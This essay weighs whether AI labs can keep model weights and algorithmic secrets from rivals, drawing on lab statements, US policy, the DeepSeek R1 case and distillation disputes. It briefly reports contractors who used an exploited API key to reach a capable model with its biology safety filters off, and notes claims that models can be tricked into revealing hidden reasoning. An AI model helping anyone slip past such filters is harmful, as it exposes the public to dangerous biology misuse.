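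Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also values algorithmic secrets highly. At a 2025 event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said he was sure people were trying to steal them and that they might be succeeding. He asked for more government help because he did not think companies could deal with industrial espionage alone.

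In November 2026 Anthropic gave up research time for security. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. A model's weights start to exist when training begins, so the protection has to be ready by then. The delay does not protect methods that researchers already know. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. After StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between models.

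Amodei also wrote that US companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *AI Security Priorities* claims that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of advantage. Given such a short lead, that seems too strong for today's models, though it might become true if automated research widened the lead.

Protecting the weights does not prevent every misuse of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took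 any weights. A spy with that kind of access to an automated researcher could use it without stealing its weights.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind bases its security targets on what a model can do. On RAND's scale, the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind therefore considers automated research a stronger reason to guard weights than help with weapons, which agrees with the argument about rediscovering secrets. Like Anthropic, it stops at SL4, and it warns that one company's precautions do much less good if others do not adopt them.

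### US policy

The US government has also paid particular attention to weights, partly because they are easier to define in law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

In his October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden made foreign operations against the US AI industry a top intelligence priority and told agencies to share information about threats with developers. These measures were not limited to model weights, so they could also help protect algorithmic secrets.

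In January 2025 the Commerce Department put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule exempted open-weight models, but companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of other models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to most countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, told agencies to help developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. The plan also called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, but put no security duties on the labs.

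States have since imposed some duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a lab might not have to report under that rule that a foreign state had stolen its best model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

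Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers should have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It also wants developers to test their defences for both weights and algorithmic secrets and to tell the government what kinds of weakness they find. But its list of reportable incidents does not include the theft of algorithmic secrets.

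## The case that neither can be kept for long

Many people doubt an assumption behind both arguments so far, that good security will keep a lab ahead. Even if a lab prevented all theft, a rival could still catch up by reading published research, hiring people who know the lab's methods, working out the methods for itself, or training a model on the answers a better one gives its customers.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that competitors "can and will replicate" even the most advanced AI, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The example fits the argument poorly, because the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design that spies had supplied. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of Soviet progress was homegrown, and the same problem comes up with AI.

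### How methods spread lawfully

The leading American labs publish much less than they used to, but several Chinese labs still publish a lot. In February 2024 DeepSeek described a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a batch of answers to one question, the system scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the batch's average more likely. The usual alternative trains a second model to estimate how well each answer is going, which takes extra memory and computing power. Anyone can use GRPO, including DeepSeek's American competitors.

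Methods also move when people change jobs. California law voids most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave one lab for another but can't take the old lab's documents. In mid-2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have given senior AI jobs to researchers from Google and OpenAI. These were ordinary hires, but researchers remember what worked at their previous lab. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, lists this among the reasons AI is hard to secure in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

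DeepSeek seems to have relied less on hiring from abroad. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work.

Independent discovery is the hardest route to document because it requires ruling out all the others. The best evidence is usually that several groups reach a similar method at about the same time, as happened with reasoning models.

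### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said publicly that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more of this training and more time to think. It kept the training recipe secret. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. Alibaba followed in November and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. Moonshot announced a reasoning model trained in a similar way the same day.

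The core of DeepSeek's recipe is short. The researchers gave their base model, V3, mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reward correct answers in the right format, without first showing the model any examples of reasoning. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. This version's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 they began with a few thousand worked examples and added further rounds of training. Within days of publication, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that played a number puzzle, so the published recipe evidently works without any undisclosed step.

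DeepSeek had published GRPO, part of what it needed, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI's announcement then provided a valuable hint that reinforcement learning on reasoning was worth a large investment. By December 2024 DeepSeek also had a strong base model, V3, which scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1 came out, Amodei said DeepSeek's work contained important innovations and continued an existing trend of falling costs.

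OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at the evidence, and Brundage wrote that he had not seen the claim "conclusively demonstrated". When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3 had trained on web pages, which contain text generated by other companies' models.

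DeepSeek may have had some help from OpenAI's outputs, but none of these accusations involves the theft of weights or a training recipe, and no public evidence points to either.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the key breakthroughs on the way to AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He named reinforcement learning as one of the likely breakthroughs. Seven months after his prediction, a Chinese lab had got it working and published it.

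He was right that American labs would fail to keep this advantage, but probably wrong about how they would lose it, since DeepSeek's earlier papers and OpenAI's announcement are enough to explain R1 without a leak. How they lost it matters more than when, because his case for secrecy depends on the claim that a rival without stolen techniques would be stuck, and that turned out to be false for the most important technique of the period.

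The forecast may still be true in ways outsiders can't check, since a competent spy leaves no public trace and other methods may have leaked later. Aschenbrenner could also reply that the labs never tried the strict compartmentalization he wanted, so R1 is evidence only about ordinary commercial security. But compartmentalization would not have hidden o1's central idea, because OpenAI advertised that idea to sell the product.

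### How far behind the rivals are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

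The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models lag further in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for Epoch AI and put the lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar lag for two slightly older models, of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

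The formula from the case for secrets, 2^(*t*/8), converts a lead of *t* months in methods into computing power. If the gaps between models were purely gaps in methods, they would be worth this much:

| What trails | Source | Months behind | Worth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | Raschka | 3 | 1.3x |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 | 1.4x |
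| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 | 1.7x to 1.8x |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 | 1.8x |
| Chinese models | Amodei, November 2026 | 6 to 12 | 1.7x to 2.8x |

Even the largest of these is slightly smaller than the threefold handicap that Aschenbrenner attributed to export controls on chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

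But the gap between two labs' models is only a rough measure of the gap between their methods, because a model's ability also depends on computing power and data. If two labs release equally good models and one used a third of the computing power, that lab's methods are about three times as efficient. A Chinese lab with few chips that trails by three months might therefore have better methods than the leader. It might also have distilled the leader's model, in which case the small gap is weak evidence of what it could build alone.

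The leader may also be further ahead than it looks. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that labs use and test their models internally for months before release. Raschka's dates start from public release, so they miss this. (Chinese labs may hold models back too.)

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, but only four to six on public ones, which developers can more easily train towards. Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose index Raschka used, has a separate index for comparing new models. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on that index, ahead of every closed model except one, which scored 58. Asia Society's estimate that the US lead over China has shrunk to two or three months is at the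 low end of these figures.

### What distillation can and can't copy

A company can distil a model it knows almost nothing about. It trains its own model on the first model's answers to hard problems, which show what good solutions look like, and it does not need to know how the first model learned to produce them. Buying the answers also costs far less than the research and failed experiments that went into the first model.

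DeepSeek measured the effect by training an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1. The small model then scored 72.6 percent on the contest mentioned above. A model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored only 47 percent.

The copy mostly learns the kinds of task that the examples cover. Copying does not reveal how to train the original, so the copier has to start again when the next model comes out. The copier's base model also limits how much the copy can learn. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A lab can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, but Amodei told ChinaTalk that people can trick models into revealing it.

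Distillation therefore works well for staying within a few months of the leading lab, but not for overtaking it. It weakens the case for guarding either algorithmic secrets or model weights against a rival who only wants to follow closely.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, and that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

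DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 percent of the total exchanges, which is hardly enough to explain its success. But that is nearly a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used in the experiment with Alibaba's model, so even a small campaign could be useful. The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and they don't measure how much the accused companies' models improved.

Anthropic has since made distillation a large part of its explanation for China's progress. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 Anthropic paper cited an estimate that Huawei would have only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity that year. The paper argued that Chinese labs stayed close anyway by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. The research that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published also accounts for some of that progress, and better security would not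 change that.

In April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese, of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share information with American labs. By July, Anthropic was calling for tighter export controls, arguing that unauthorised distillation was rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegation and accused the United States of politicising the issue (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance*).

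### The open-weight argument

When Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued roughly that a lab might as well release its models if states will get them anyway. He wrote that America's adversaries were great at espionage and that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive was relatively easy. The largest version of Llama 3.1 would fit on one, since its 405 billion parameters take up about 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Zuckerberg concluded that a world of closed models would probably leave the best ones with a few big companies and hostile states, while start-ups and universities went without.

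The argument that neither can be kept for long holds better when the thief is a state than when it is anyone else. Even if only a top intelligence service could steal a model, any criminal or amateur can get it once its developer publishes it.

Meta later became more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and in April 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Spark. Amodei had told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that companies that start with open weights often stop once they need to make a profit.

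The wider industry still argues for open weights. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia are among the signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They argue that open weights spread access, strengthen competition and let more people look for flaws, and that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached". They also defend distillation as a widely used technique, but accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern. OpenAI could therefore sign the letter and still object to what it says DeepSeek did.

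Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied within days that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering one for Chinese models. Amodei thought a ban would miss the main danger, because the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army and security services. He wanted stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while developing a defence would take years.

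### Could better security make things worse?

Peter Jordan argues in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that stronger security could intensify the race to build AGI. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit much from training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous. Each improvement in security brings the world slightly closer to the second case.

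Jordan admits that the evidence doesn't fit the theory well. State spies could probably steal models from any leading lab, yet investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI. A likely reason is that a few months of exclusive sales are worth a lot, and a thief still needs chips and customers. If so, modest security improvements would not change the incentive to race much. Jordan also leaves out misuse, and says the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that.

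A large lead might be dangerous for another reason. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent.

Amodei draws the opposite conclusion about leads. He told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years "isn't feasible", but that a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe, while two evenly matched countries would both feel they had to rush. Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains which capabilities the lead has to cover or how a small advantage would produce military domination. A lead also makes AI systems safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work.

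### Brundage's reply

Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that protecting AI from top state attackers is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth the effort. He accepts most of their evidence, including that attackers need to succeed only once, that staff resent restrictions, and that no lab was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor when he wrote in early 2025. He also suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome.

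But he thinks that labs can protect the weights, because they are large and few people need to handle them directly. He compares them to the private keys behind secure websites, which companies routinely protect even though the keys would be worth billions to a thief and billions of people rely on them. The comparison makes protecting weights look a little easier than it is, because a key can stay inside one small device, whereas a popular model has to run on thousands of chips. He wants to make stealing the weights much more expensive than training an equivalent model, rather than impossible, and he wants governments to help pay for the technology.

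In his view, this argument holds despite distillation, because a distilled copy can still fall short of the original. Even if R1 did benefit from o1, it scored below OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks. Some attackers will want the real weights, especially those of an unreleased model, which outsiders cannot distil.

A lead of a few months can also be worth more than the formula for computing power implies. METR found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one a year ahead can handle tasks about ten times as long. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the best closed models, even though open-weight models are much cheaper, because the closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

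A few months can help defenders too. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That may be right about the long run, but Delaney and Acharya suggest giving security firms early access to new models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. By AISI's figures, the firms would have roughly four to seven months before an open-weight model caught up, and much less if someone stole the weights first.
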